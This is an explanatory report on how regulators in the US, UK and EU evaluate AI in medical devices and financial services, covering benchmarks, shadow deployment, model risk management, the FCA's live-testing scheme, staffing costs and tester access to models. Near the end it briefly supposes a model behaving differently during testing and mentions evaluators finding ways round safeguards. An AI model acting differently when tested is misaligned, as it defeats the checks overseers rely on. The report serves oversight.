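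FDA reviewers have usually relied on tests over a representative sample of inputs and outputs, but for generative AI devices the range "may be too large for such testing to be practical" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). A stroke detector receives brain scans and returns a flag or no flag. But people using an app that asks about their chest pain and tells them whether to go to hospital could describe the pain in any words, leave out their heart condition or change the subject to their mother's diabetes. The FDA's proposed alternative borrows from the way medicine assesses doctors, who qualify without having faced every case they will meet.

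A company would need more evidence the higher its device stood on two axes: how independently the device acts, and how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. The first axis runs from giving information, to directing someone to act, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. In examples of the second that Innolitics reproduces, advice to put hydrocortisone on poison ivy is low-risk, while advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain is high-risk, even though the app only supplies words.

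The FDA would look at what an output does in practice. An instruction may still count as one even if it adds "talk to your doctor", according to law firm Hall Render's summary, *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). A conversation can also begin with general information and drift towards telling the patient what to do. The agency would count both missed emergencies and unnecessary referrals. An app that sent everybody with chest pain to hospital would never miss a heart attack, but it would fill emergency departments with people who had heartburn.

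**Benchmarking.** The company would next test the finished product on a large set of cases outside the clinic. It would fix the cases, the scoring and the acceptance threshold beforehand. The FDA lists ten things that such tests might measure, including whether the device recognises an emergency, indicates when its answer is uncertain, stays within its intended role when users try to get it to do more, answers reworded questions consistently and works equally well for people with different accents and levels of literacy. For the chest pain app, testers might describe the same heart attack in forty ways and count how often the app tells the patient to go to hospital.

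The FDA suggests that the answers be marked by experts who are independent of both the device company and the developer of the underlying model, and it would apply the same condition to another AI model used as a marker. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is also considering whether outside bodies could keep the test sets. That would help because a foundation model may already have been trained on the questions, and even the answers, from public tests.

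**Clinical confirmation.** A device can do well on written cases and fail with frightened patients, so the company would also test it in real or realistic conditions. The FDA describes five ways of doing this, which for the chest pain app might look like this:

- Retrospective evaluation: the company runs the app on what past patients told nurses and compares its advice with what turned out to be wrong with them.
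- Shadow deployment: the app runs alongside a hospital's telephone service and records its advice, but neither staff nor patients see it, so a bad answer harms nobody.
- Standardised patients: actors who have learned a set of symptoms use the app.
- Clinician adjudication: doctors review real cases and judge whether the app's advice was right.
- A prospective study: patients use the app under a research plan written in advance, perhaps with random assignment.

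The choice would depend on risk, and the FDA says that not every device would need a prospective study. Shadow deployment looks particularly useful because it tests the device on the real mix of patients before anyone can rely on it. But it cannot show how people react to the device's advice. If half the users ignore sound advice from the app, or a tired nurse accepts its answers without thinking, the hospital will discover this only after the shadow period ends.

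**Retesting after sale.** The scores from before sale would serve as a baseline. The company would repeat the tests periodically against thresholds fixed in advance, as Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes. It would also repeat them after a change to the model, its instructions or its filters. Independent clinicians might also review samples of real conversations. The FDA asks whether other AI programs could do some of the monitoring, but accepts that somebody would need to evaluate those programs too.

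A small company that builds the chest pain app on a large developer's foundation model may know little about how the developer trained the model or when it will change. The FDA suggests that the developer could send the agency a confidential file covering the model's design, training data sources, known failures and results for different groups of patients, along with the developer's promises to give notice of updates. Companies that use the model could then, with permission, refer to the file without reading it. A lawyer interviewed by MedTech Dive compared this to a gel capsule maker telling the FDA what is in the capsule without telling the drug companies that buy it.

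A file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device company would still have to prove that its own product was safe and effective. The scheme would also be voluntary. The FDA recognises that developers have little incentive to disclose, and a developer that earns almost nothing from medical devices may not take part. Device companies might do better to demand notice of updates in their contracts, if they are large enough customers to get it.

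### More uncertainty before sale, closer monitoring after

The FDA is considering the paper's most consequential idea, which is to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a generative device's benefits and risks if the company monitors it more closely once it is on sale.

Innolitics argues strongly for giving up evidence before sale in return for monitoring afterwards. It says a study before sale tests one version of the device on one set of patients, months before launch, and the cost can bankrupt a small company before it has earned anything. Monitoring continues as patients and software change, and it can catch failures that nobody thought to test for. The consultancy would gain from an easier path to market and from selling monitoring systems, but it is right that a study of one version is poor evidence about a product that changes every few months. It also says that any serious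 manufacturer will monitor its product anyway, which weakens its case, because the FDA would be giving up evidence in return for monitoring that those companies would have done regardless.

Whether monitoring can replace earlier evidence depends largely on whether anyone will notice the errors. Suppose that software drafts radiology reports and a radiologist corrects each draft before signing it. The company could see from the corrections within days that an update had made the drafts worse. The chest pain app's most dangerous errors would be harder to detect. If it tells a man to stay at home and he has a heart attack that night, an ambulance may take him to a hospital where staff have never heard of the app, and the company's records will show only a short conversation with no sign of a problem. Needless referrals would be easier to find, since those patients go to hospital and are sent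 home. A company that relied on complaints could therefore end up correcting the less dangerous error.

The trade therefore seems reasonable for supervised devices whose mistakes are discovered quickly and do limited harm. It seems a poor one for devices that advise patients directly about emergencies, unless the company can find out what happened to those patients. The FDA would also have to be willing to withdraw a product that hospitals depend on, which is harder than refusing it at the start.

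The American Hospital Association sent its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) in response to an FDA request for views on measuring how AI devices perform in real use. The association argued that gaps remain in the agency's oversight of that performance, 24x7 Magazine reported. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that she welcomed the FDA's attention to monitoring because current standards are too loose. She thinks vendors are responsible for keeping their products working well, but says that in her experience "that's not always happening".

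The FDA's guidance on weighing benefits and risks already allows some remaining questions about effectiveness to be settled with evidence gathered after sale, but *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) says the agency has been reluctant to accept such evidence in practice. Lenz is a device regulation expert at a law firm that represents companies before the FDA. The agency may now be becoming more willing. Its TEMPO pilot lets some companies collect data from real patients without needing authorisation before sale. One of them, Limbic, uses an AI voice agent to provide cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone. The pilot's results could show whether companies do the monitoring they promise, which would be better evidence than any in the discussion so far.

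### Where would the pass mark come from?

Lenz also raises the more basic objection that the FDA does not discuss how a company should write the requirements for a generative device, though it acknowledges that such a device gives varied outputs and may keep changing. Lenz thinks this question should come before the discussion of risk and testing methods. In ordinary device engineering, a company first writes down what the device must do, then bases its acceptance criteria on that. An infusion pump that must deliver 5 millilitres an hour passes if it does so within a stated tolerance. Without such requirements, a company could carry out every step in the paper, with independent markers and real patients, and still have no principled reason to set its pass mark at 90% rather than 99%.

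As a partial answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice", as quoted in Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026). If nurses on a telephone line send 92% of heart attack patients to hospital, the app would have to send at least 92% on the same calls. This ties the threshold to something measurable and avoids demanding a perfection that nobody expects of nurses.

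Comparing an AI app with clinicians leaves several questions open. The company has to choose between generalists and specialists, who would set very different standards for the same task. Nurses and an app with the same average score can also make different mistakes. The nurses might miss ambiguous cases, while the app misses a few that any nurse would catch. Some apps do things no clinician does, such as talking to a patient every night for a year. The company must also test enough cases to distinguish a score of 92% from one of 88%, and the FDA has asked for advice on sample size.

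The FDA received more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, the professional society for people who work in medical regulation. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation whose members include device makers and foundation model developers, supports the two axes in principle but finds no consistent basis for placing a device on either. Two companies with nearly identical chest pain apps might classify them differently, and FDA reviewers would lack a common standard for deciding which was right. The Chamber also worries that if boundaries are sharp, a small difference in description will bring a much heavier burden, and companies will design products to fit the boundary rather than to address the risk. Covington notes that the FDA has not explained how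 the axes fit with the three risk classes that American law already uses for devices.

The Chamber also objects to the word "competency", which it thinks could suggest that a device has general, human-like ability. It would rather have companies show how well a device does each specific task, where it fails and what protects patients when it does. The objection to the word is sensible, and testing specific tasks would also partly answer Lenz's objection, because a pass mark is easier to justify for "recognises a heart attack" than for "is clinically competent". Someone would still have to set the pass mark, though. The Chamber wants industry and standards bodies to help develop the evaluation standards, which would bring in expertise but also give companies a say in how strict their own tests are.

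Hospitals and doctors worry instead that they will be held responsible. Groups representing them have asked the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative devices, arguing that the makers are best placed to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). That argument is reasonable for evaluation before sale. It is less clear after sale, because only the hospital knows what happened to the patient, and the company cannot monitor outcomes unless someone reports them.

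### The British regulator's trials

Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has less control over individual products than the FDA does, and a British company with a new AI device may never have to persuade an MHRA reviewer that it works. Manufacturers of the lowest-risk devices declare their own compliance and register with the agency. For riskier devices, a third-party assessor called an approved body examines the evidence, while the MHRA supervises the assessors and monitors devices on the market.

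The MHRA has used a trial scheme, the AI Airlock, to learn about products that don't fit its rules well. It chose five technologies for a pilot in December 2024 and seven more for a second round in 2025. Companies, MHRA staff, approved bodies and the health service work together on how to test a product and what evidence would be convincing. In the pilot, Philips looked at using AI to write the summary of a radiology report, and another company, Newton's Tree, worked on a system to detect when a hospital's AI starts to perform worse. Taking part does not give a product approval.

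A dozen products are too few to show how often medical AI fails, and companies that volunteer for close examination are probably more careful than most. The Airlock is better suited to working out methods, such as how to count invented findings in a radiology summary, which the MHRA can then turn into general guidance. The FDA raises many of the same questions in its discussion paper, but the MHRA can watch a company try to answer them with an actual product.

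In September 2025 the MHRA also set up a National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to advise it on new rules. The commission, chaired by Alastair Denniston, a professor and eye doctor, was due to make its recommendations in 2026. Its call for evidence covered whether the existing rules are adequate, how to keep patients safe as AI products change after sale, and how to divide responsibility between manufacturers, health organisations and clinicians.

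## How do financial regulators check AI?

A bank can usually start using a new credit-scoring model or debt chatbot without showing it to a regulator first. Supervisors rely mainly on a process called model risk management. The bank tests its own models, a separate team inside the bank challenges the results, and the supervisor examines how well both did their work. This process developed around models that predict numbers, such as how many borrowers will fail to repay, and it works less well for chatbots.

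### How model risk management works

Suppose a bank builds a model that predicts which borrowers will default. The developers train it on past loans and test it on others they had set aside. A second team, the validators, then looks for faults. They might find that most of the data came from salaried borrowers, although the bank also plans to use the model for the self-employed. They can ask for changes, restrict the model to salaried borrowers, or advise against using it at all.

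Once the model is in use, the bank compares its predictions with what happened. If the model predicted that 400 of 10,000 borrowers would default and 600 did, the bank has to find out why. The economy may have worsened, or the model may have been inaccurate from the start.

The supervisor does not normally run these tests. An examiner asks for the bank's list of models, picks a few important ones, reads the validators' reports and follows up on their criticisms. If the bank launched a model despite the validators' objections, the examiner will want to know who overruled them.

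American regulators, including the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, set out this approach in April 2011 in guidance known as SR 11-7. Its central idea was "effective challenge", which means that the people who criticise a model need enough expertise to find its faults, an incentive to look for them and enough influence to get them fixed. The guidance also covered models that a bank buys from another company, even when the seller keeps the details secret.

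The arrangement works best when the bank itself suffers from a bad model. A lender that underestimates defaults loses money, so it has good reason to listen to its validators. It has less reason to listen when the model calculates how much capital it must hold against losses, because understating the risk lets it hold less. Supervisors therefore require banks to get permission before using their own models for that purpose. When a debt chatbot gives poor advice, the customer suffers most of the harm, and the bank may not notice.

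### What replaced SR 11-7?

SR 11-7 is no longer in force. On 17 April 2026 the three main federal bank regulators issued new guidance, and the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) states that it "supersedes and replaces" the 2011 letter. The regulators also withdrew several related documents, listed in Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), including a 1997 document on how examiners should review credit-scoring models.

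The new guidance keeps much of the earlier method. It still discusses testing, validation, monitoring and products bought from vendors, and RegAlert's *Interagency Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies independent challenge as one of the guidance's main themes. But banks now have more freedom to decide how much checking each model needs. The regulators expect the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets, though a smaller bank with many complex models may need it too.

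The new guidance is also explicitly non-binding. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". SR 11-7 was also guidance, but Orrick notes that banks and their suppliers relied on it heavily. Examiners can still object to a model that endangers a bank or breaks a law, but not merely because the bank has departed from the guidance. This weakens the supervisor's role in a system that depends on banks checking themselves.

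The guidance excludes generative AI and also agentic AI, which carries out tasks such as making payments by itself. The regulators describe both as "novel and rapidly evolving". Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* points out that other kinds of AI remain covered. A machine-learning model that predicts defaults is covered, for example, but a debt chatbot built on a large language model is not. A bank could combine the two kinds by having a language model summarise an applicant's bank statements and feeding the summary into a conventional credit-scoring model. The guidance would apply to the scoring model but apparently not to the summary, even though the summary could contain a damaging mistake.

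There is a reasonable case for leaving generative AI out of the guidance, which defines a model as something that turns data into "quantitative estimates". A chatbot's advice is not an estimate that a bank can compare with next year's defaults, so applying rules written for forecasts to chatbots might produce a lot of paperwork and few useful tests. But banks are already using the technology, and an opinion article in American Banker complains that the regulators have left them to sort out the risks themselves. In April the regulators promised to ask "in the near future" for information on banks' use of AI. In July, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned.

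### The British rules

In Britain, both the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) have an interest in a large bank's AI. The PRA is part of the Bank of England and oversees banks' financial soundness.

The PRA's supervisory statement on model risk management, SS1/23, took effect in May 2024. Under it, the PRA expects a bank to identify its models and rank them by risk, put a senior manager in charge, develop the models carefully, have them independently validated and limit the damage when one performs poorly. Unlike the new American guidance, the statement doesn't exclude generative AI. Its definition of a model allows for outputs that are not numbers, so a chatbot's text could count. The statement applies only to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital, which many smaller banks don't have. It doesn't cover credit card companies that aren't banks.

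The FCA has no equivalent document for AI and relies on its existing rules. A guide by the compliance company GLACIS (2026) quotes the regulator as saying it will intervene in "egregious failures that are not dealt with", and notes that firms get no prescriptive checklist. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says five bodies have produced material on AI in British finance within 18 months, each with a different mandate and different legal tools. A large bank with a debt chatbot might need to show the PRA that its validators had examined the model, and give the FCA separate evidence that customers were getting good outcomes.

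### AI Live Testing

AI Live Testing, a voluntary scheme, brings the FCA closer to AI outputs than ordinary supervision does. Firms apply to join, and those the FCA selects get help from its staff and from Advai, a London company that specialises in automated testing of AI.

Seven firms joined the first group, which began work in October 2025. Besides the three banks already mentioned, they were Gain Credit, Homeprotect, Scottish Widows and Snorkl, according to the FCA. Eight joined the second group, which started testing in April 2026. QA Financial, a trade publication on software testing, lists them as Barclays, UBS, Experian, GoCardless, Aereve, Coadjute, Palindrome and Scottish Widows again. The two groups include 14 different firms, out of the tens of thousands that the FCA regulates. The second group's projects include AI agents that make payments, systems that detect money laundering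 and tools that explain credit scores to consumers.

Applicants need a system that already works as a prototype. *Live Updates*, a website that tracks regulation, describes a three-phase process for which a firm prepares documents on six parts of its system:

- the model
- the setting in which the firm will use it, and the main risks
- governance
- human oversight
- the methods for evaluating it
- the controls on what goes in and what comes out

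The list closely matches the definition of an "AI system" that QA Financial quotes from Ed Towers, a head of department in the FCA's data science unit. The scope is sensible because it covers the whole system.

The FCA says the support helps firms to "develop, assess and deploy" their AI, and that Advai provides independent technical evidence. For a debt chatbot, Advai's kind of testing might involve running thousands of invented conversations, changing one detail at a time and recording when the advice changes. The firms also work on how to monitor a system once real customers are using it and who should be responsible for it.

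Before the scheme began, firms asked what score would be good enough. The FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) reports 67 responses, 15 of them from regulated firms. Respondents asked whether 90% accuracy was enough or whether a system needed 95%, and how the answer should vary between uses. They also asked whether AI that performs as well as a human is ready for use, or whether it should have to do significantly better. One firm said that people tend to expect an AI system to be perfect or nearly so, even when it already does better than a human could. The document summarises these views without giving the FCA's own.

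Some respondents hoped that live testing would replace "static documentation" with evidence of how a system behaves under stress, which would improve on reading validators' reports. Respondents also wanted the scheme kept separate from the FCA's supervision of firms. Separation probably makes firms more candid about faults, since they have less reason to fear punishment, but it also makes the scheme a poor substitute for inspection. The firms that volunteer, like those in the MHRA's Airlock, are probably more careful than most.

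So far the FCA has published the summary of responses, the names of the participants, a description of their projects and practice examples drawn partly from the scheme. An evaluation report is due in the first quarter of 2027, after the second group finishes testing. It will be much more useful to other regulators if it covers which tests found faults that the firms had missed, how much the testing cost and whether any firm abandoned or delayed a product as a result, not just whether participants found the process helpful.

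### What the FCA found in October 2026

The FCA published the practice examples on 19 October. The House of Commons Treasury Committee had recommended at the start of the year that the FCA publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of 2026. According to LawFuel, the examples cover three areas: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and the ability to keep services running. The FCA drew them from its supervision of firms, its contacts with industry and its testing schemes.

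Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that the regulator detected failings at more than 200 companies. Without knowing how many firms the FCA looked at, or how serious each failing was, readers cannot tell from this count whether most firms manage AI badly. The failings might range from a missing signature to a chatbot that gives dangerous advice.

The examples on testing deal with how a system's results vary between groups of customers, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). A bank following this practice would report its debt chatbot's results separately for, for example, customers with poor English or a serious illness. In *Data Quality for AI Governance*, Wraight (2026) summarises the findings as weak oversight, unclear accountability, gaps in monitoring, and governance that lags behind the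 use of AI.

Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, added in a speech that day that firms' reports of major incidents should cover significant AI failures and near misses. Near misses could be particularly informative. If a bank's chatbot quoted the wrong interest rate to 300 customers and staff corrected it before anyone paid, the bank would have little harm to report, but another bank with the same supplier would want to know about the error.

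The examples of good and poor practice introduce no new requirements, but lawyers expect the FCA to step up both supervision and enforcement. LawFuel advises firms to compare each of their uses of AI with the examples and to have evidence ready. BCLP lawyer David Rundle (2026) argues that the findings do little to clarify what the regulator expects. His criticism has some merit, because a bank that splits its test results by customer group might find that its chatbot fails disabled customers twice as often as others, and would still have to work out how large a gap the Consumer Duty permits. The examples can help a bank decide what to check, but the FCA would have to base any enforcement case on existing rules.

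### The Mills Review and chatbots outside the FCA's remit

The FCA says general-purpose chatbots fall outside its remit, but that a tool built specifically to give financial advice would probably fall inside it, EconoTimes reports. The same advice can therefore be regulated or unregulated depending on what the company designed the product to do. If a customer in debt asks ChatGPT, rather than her bank's chatbot, which bill to pay first, the FCA's rules do not apply to the answer.

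The Mills Review examined this problem as part of a wider study of how AI might change retail financial services by 2030. The FCA launched the review in January 2026 and published it, with seven recommendations, on 6 July. The review identified easier access to financial services as a possible benefit of AI. The risks it identified included fraud, cyberattacks and the concentration of the market in a few companies. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* says that the Consumer Duty and the senior managers' rules will stay as they are, and that the FCA will review the boundary of its remit within three to six months, so by early January 2027. Scottish Legal News' *FCA weighs AI regulation as review warns of risks to financial consumers* says that the FCA was considering whether it should oversee ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

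Many people do not know where the boundary of regulation is. In July the FCA surveyed 666 adults aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were thinking of buying some. About 80% of the less experienced investors had used AI for help with investing, and 44% of the younger respondents wrongly believed that financial information from AI was regulated. In an earlier survey of 5,026 consumers, the FCA described someone who had received investment advice from a general-purpose AI tool, and only 40% recognised that this person had no formal route to compensation or other redress. The first survey covered a narrow group, so its figures are weak evidence about older people or those without savings. The second was much larger and suggests that the confusion is widespread.

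The FCA's immediate response was to ask AI companies for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers", without setting a deadline. A disclaimer might correct the mistaken belief about regulation, but it would not improve the advice, and people who see the same warning under every answer may stop reading it. The FDA's discussion paper was stricter about medical chatbots, because an instruction to a patient could still count as an instruction even with a warning attached.

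In September, members of the House of Lords pressed the FCA on whether platforms like ChatGPT should be regulated (Hughes, 2026, *FCA pressed by Lords over regulating ChatGPT*). Regulating them would let the FCA demand evidence about the answers that millions of people receive. Regulation would be difficult to do well, because a general chatbot can discuss debts, divorces and recipes in the same conversation, and the FCA would have to separate regulated advice from everything else. AI companies might respond by making their chatbots refuse all financial questions, which would hurt people who cannot afford an adviser.

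A narrower change might work better. The FCA could regulate a chatbot only when it recommends a particular product or acts on a customer's money. The regulator is already paying more attention to AI that takes actions. Rusu said the FCA would work with AI developers and others on how to identify an AI agent, what authority a customer has given it and who is accountable for what it does. In November the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms, but the FCA cannot enforce them on companies outside its remit.

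### Controls that a supervisor cannot easily verify

The Financial Stability Board, an international body of central banks, finance ministries and regulators from major economies, opened a consultation in June 2026 on the controls financial firms should have over AI. The board cannot bind firms itself, so it depends on its members to put its recommendations into effect.

The main objection to the consultation is that it lists controls but does not specify how a supervisor would verify them. For example, a bank may report that an employee reviews every loan decision its AI proposes. But if she has forty seconds for each case and has agreed with the AI 4,998 times out of the last 5,000, an examiner cannot tell from the policy whether the AI is excellent or she is approving its decisions without checking them. The supervisor could ask the bank to add 50 wrong recommendations to her queue and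 count how many she catches. A standard that required this result would be much harder to meet with paperwork alone than one that required human review.

International standards have to suit countries with very different banks and laws, so some vagueness is understandable. The board could still attach an example of acceptable evidence to each control and let national supervisors adapt it.

### Should the regulator run its own tests?

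Regulators would need far more staff if they tested every model themselves instead of relying on banks' own tests. A large bank can have hundreds of models, and it already holds the data, employs people who understand the models and can see which borrowers later repaid. A regulator that did its own testing might also share the blame if a bank's chatbot harmed customers, because the bank would point out that the chatbot had passed the regulator's tests.

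Financial regulators have directly tested the advice firms give customers before. In 2012 the FCA's predecessor, the Financial Services Authority, sent mystery shoppers to six large firms to ask for investment advice. About one in ten shoppers got unsuitable advice, even though the firms had compliance departments and written procedures. A chatbot is much easier to test this way than a branch. If the regulator could get test accounts, it could put the same 500 debt problems to every bank's chatbot in an afternoon and repeat the test a month later, though marking the answers would take longer.

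Direct testing has the greatest advantage when many banks depend on one supplier. Suppose that twenty banks build debt chatbots on the same foundation model, and each bank's monthly test includes ten customers who write in fragments. An update to the model raises the failure rate for these customers from one in ten to three in ten. A typical bank would then see three failures instead of one, which it might attribute to chance. Anyone who saw all the results together would count about 60 failures in 200 conversations instead of 20, and would know that something had gone wrong.

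Banks' validators are also at a disadvantage when another company owns the model. Respondents to the FCA said that suppliers may be unable or unwilling to disclose known biases or margins of error, and that suppliers continuously update large models without users seeing the changes. Some said that firms therefore tend to rely on models they have built themselves, but a small lender cannot realistically build its own large language model. TheCityUK, which represents the financial industry, reported that its members wanted clarity on how the rules apply when supply chains are complex and technology providers are unregulated. In October, the FCA responded that firms remain responsible for AI they buy, and it warned of "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*). This responsibility gives a bank a reason to bargain for information,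 but it doesn't give a small bank much bargaining power.

Shared models can also make separate firms behave alike. QA Financial reports that the Bank of England has been simulating what might happen if AI trading agents all respond to a shock in the same way. Even if each firm's agent passes its own tests, prices could collapse because the agents all sell at once. In *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, the FCA's chief executive, Rathi (2026), promises more emphasis on "system-wide risk awareness", but reviewing one bank's models at a time is badly suited to finding this kind of risk.

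Supervisors already have a method between reading banks' reports and doing all the testing themselves. Each year, European banks that use their own models to calculate capital must run them on the same set of portfolios, so that supervisors can see which banks produce unusually low estimates of risk. The FCA could similarly write one set of test conversations for chatbots, require banks to run it and compare the results by supplier. If every chatbot built on a particular model started to miss the same signs of distress, the FCA could raise the problem with the supplier. It could do so under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, which lets the Treasury designate a supplier as critical to the financial system and so bring its services to banks under the regulators' oversight.

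## Do regulators have the staff and access to test AI?

If the FCA wrote a single set of test conversations for all banks' chatbots, it would need staff to run them and mark the answers, as well as access to each chatbot. Regulators differ widely in how many such staff they employ, and access often depends on the goodwill of the companies that own the models.

### What one test programme needs

Testing a debt chatbot properly takes several kinds of people. Debt specialists decide which answers are acceptable and recognise the bad ones. Statisticians work out how many cases the test needs and which groups of customers to compare. Engineers connect to the chatbot, record every conversation and make sure someone else could repeat the test.

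The test cases have to resemble what real customers write, so the testers will probably want the bank's own transcripts with the names removed. They also need the exact version of the system customers use, including the bank's instructions, its filters and a safe copy of the account data. Computing costs little for a thousand conversations, but it can cost a lot for a self-driving car that has to cover millions of simulated miles.

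The table gives a rough estimate for one version of one chatbot. The times are assumptions, based on a 35-hour week and a test of 1,000 conversations.

| Task | Assumption | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Agree how to mark an answer | Three people, two weeks each | 210 |
| Write the cases | Specialists spend an hour on each of 200 cases; software makes four variants of each; a person checks each variant for three minutes | 240 |
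| Connect to the chatbot and run the test | One engineer, four weeks | 140 |
| Mark the answers | Two specialists spend ten minutes each on every conversation; a third spends 20 minutes on each of the 150 they disagree about | 383 |
| Design the sample and analyse the results | One statistician, four weeks | 140 |
| Deal with legal questions, security and the report | One person, four weeks | 140 |
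| Total | | 1,253 |

The first test would take about ten months for one person who can spend 1,500 hours a year on it, and would cost about £100,000 at £80 an hour for salary and overheads. A regulator that repeated the test after each of three updates could reuse the cases and the marking guide, so each repeat might take 473 hours, most of it marking. The year's total would be 2,672 hours, or roughly £214,000.

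AI could do much of this work. If a model marked all 1,000 conversations and specialists checked a random 200, the specialists would spend about 77 hours on marking instead of 383, and the year's total would fall to around 1,450 hours. The marking model would have to be independent of the chatbot's developers, as the FDA has suggested for medical devices.

The estimate covers only verification. Somebody would have to follow customers for months to find out whether they ended up with debts they could manage. Testing a medical app would cost much more if it required patient records and follow-up.

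### Specialist staff and budgets

In February 2026 three British regulators described their resources to the Joint Committee on Human Rights. Ofcom, which regulates communications and online safety, seemed the best equipped. Andrew Breeze, one of its directors, said it employed around 100 technology experts and around 60 specialists in AI and machine learning. He said the pace of change was the biggest challenge, but that Ofcom had the resources to meet it. If those 60 specialists set aside their other work and only tested products like the debt chatbot, at 2,672 hours per product, they could cover about 34 products a year.

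The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) enforces equality law in Britain, so it would have an interest in a chatbot that served disabled customers badly. Its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, told the committee that its budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, when that was the minimum it needed to perform its legal functions. She expected only a small increase in the coming year and described the freeze as a 35% cut over ten years, presumably after inflation. The EHRC had also taken on new work over that time, such as gender pay gap reporting. Testing one chatbot for a year, at the estimate above, would use more than 1% of its budget. The contrast with Ofcom is partly because Ofcom charges fees to the companies it regulates, while the EHRC depends on a government grant.

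William Malcolm of the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, said his organisation could always do more with more money but worked within its budget. He also mentioned the office's new powers to require technical reports, which could reduce the work for its own staff.

These are officials' accounts of their own organisations, and officials may have reasons to ask for money or to sound in control. But ministers have offered little money. In February 2024 the government announced £10 million to help regulators develop AI skills, which would be less than £800,000 each if split equally among the 13 or so regulators with an interest in AI. The House of Commons science committee judged this clearly insufficient.

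Britain's strongest testing team works outside the regulators, at the AI Security Institute. The institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper from the defence think tank RUSI (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with bringing top technical talent into government despite paying less than private companies. However, the institute's tests concentrate on security.

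The European Commission started enforcing the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models in August 2026 with a team of 36, Stan reported. Article 70 of the AI Act requires member states to give their national authorities enough staff with an in-depth understanding of AI, data and computing. How well member states comply will matter more once the high-risk rules apply.

The US health department announced in March 2025 that it would cut about 3,500 full-time jobs at the FDA, but said the cuts would not affect medical device reviewers. These reviewers rely on colleagues who write guidance, run computer systems and do research, so the agency could lose testing capacity even if it keeps all its reviewers. The number of jobs cut is weak evidence about the agency's AI expertise, but a shrinking agency will probably find it harder to start a large testing programme.

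### What each level of access allows

Hurel and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to a model. Applied to the debt chatbot, they might work like this:

| Access | What the tester gets | What the tester could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only ("black box") | Replies and basic documents | How often the chatbot gives bad advice, and to which customers |
| Partial ("grey box") | Also the probabilities behind each word, some internal values, hidden instructions and more detailed records; perhaps permission to retrain the model on new examples | Whether a good answer was a close call, whether the instructions caused a fault, and how easily retraining removes a safeguard |
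| Full ("white box") | Also the model's weights, training data and development records | Whether the training data contained the test questions, whether the developer already knew of a fault, and what happens inside the model when it gives a bad answer |

The weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training. Anyone who has them, and enough computing power, can run the model.

A tester who sees only the chatbot's answers could establish that it gives worse advice to people who write in broken English, but she might be wrong about why. The model may have misunderstood them, or the bank's filter may have blocked messages with too many misspelt words. Hurel and colleagues cite an argument by Stephen Casper and others that testers who rely only on answers can misidentify causes because they don't know how the developer designed the model. The tester's choice of questions can also bias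 the result, and she can try only a limited number.

Full access probably gives the most accurate picture of a model's risks. But Hurel and colleagues studied outside evaluators who test leading models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks, and they excluded government regulators. A sector regulator could often manage with less. For the debt chatbot, it would want a large number of answers, the bank's instructions and filter records, and notice of any change to the model. Access to the weights would help little in counting how many customers got bad advice. It would matter more if the regulator suspected that the model behaved differently during testing, or if a rare failure could be disastrous.

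Developers and evaluators have not agreed on the minimum access that evaluators need. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models promise outside evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". The code does not define "sufficient", so a company and an evaluator can both believe they are following it while disagreeing about whether the evaluator should see the training data.

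### Protecting trade secrets during a test

Developers have good reasons to be careful about giving regulators access to their models. Someone who stole the weights would have the product of an enormous investment, and a competitor could use the model's answers to build an imitation. Hackers might steal an evaluator's password, or a company might forget to close the account after the test. An evaluator who finds a way around a model's safeguards would also have information useful to criminals. Companies may also fear embarrassing results, but that is a poor reason to refuse a regulator access.

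Most of these risks have familiar remedies. Hurel and colleagues recommend giving evaluators only the access a particular test requires, for a limited time, and enforcing those limits with technical controls and contracts. Google supported their work, and people from leading AI companies took part in the workshops behind it. The paper may therefore reflect developers' concerns more than regulators' needs, but its principles would suit both groups.

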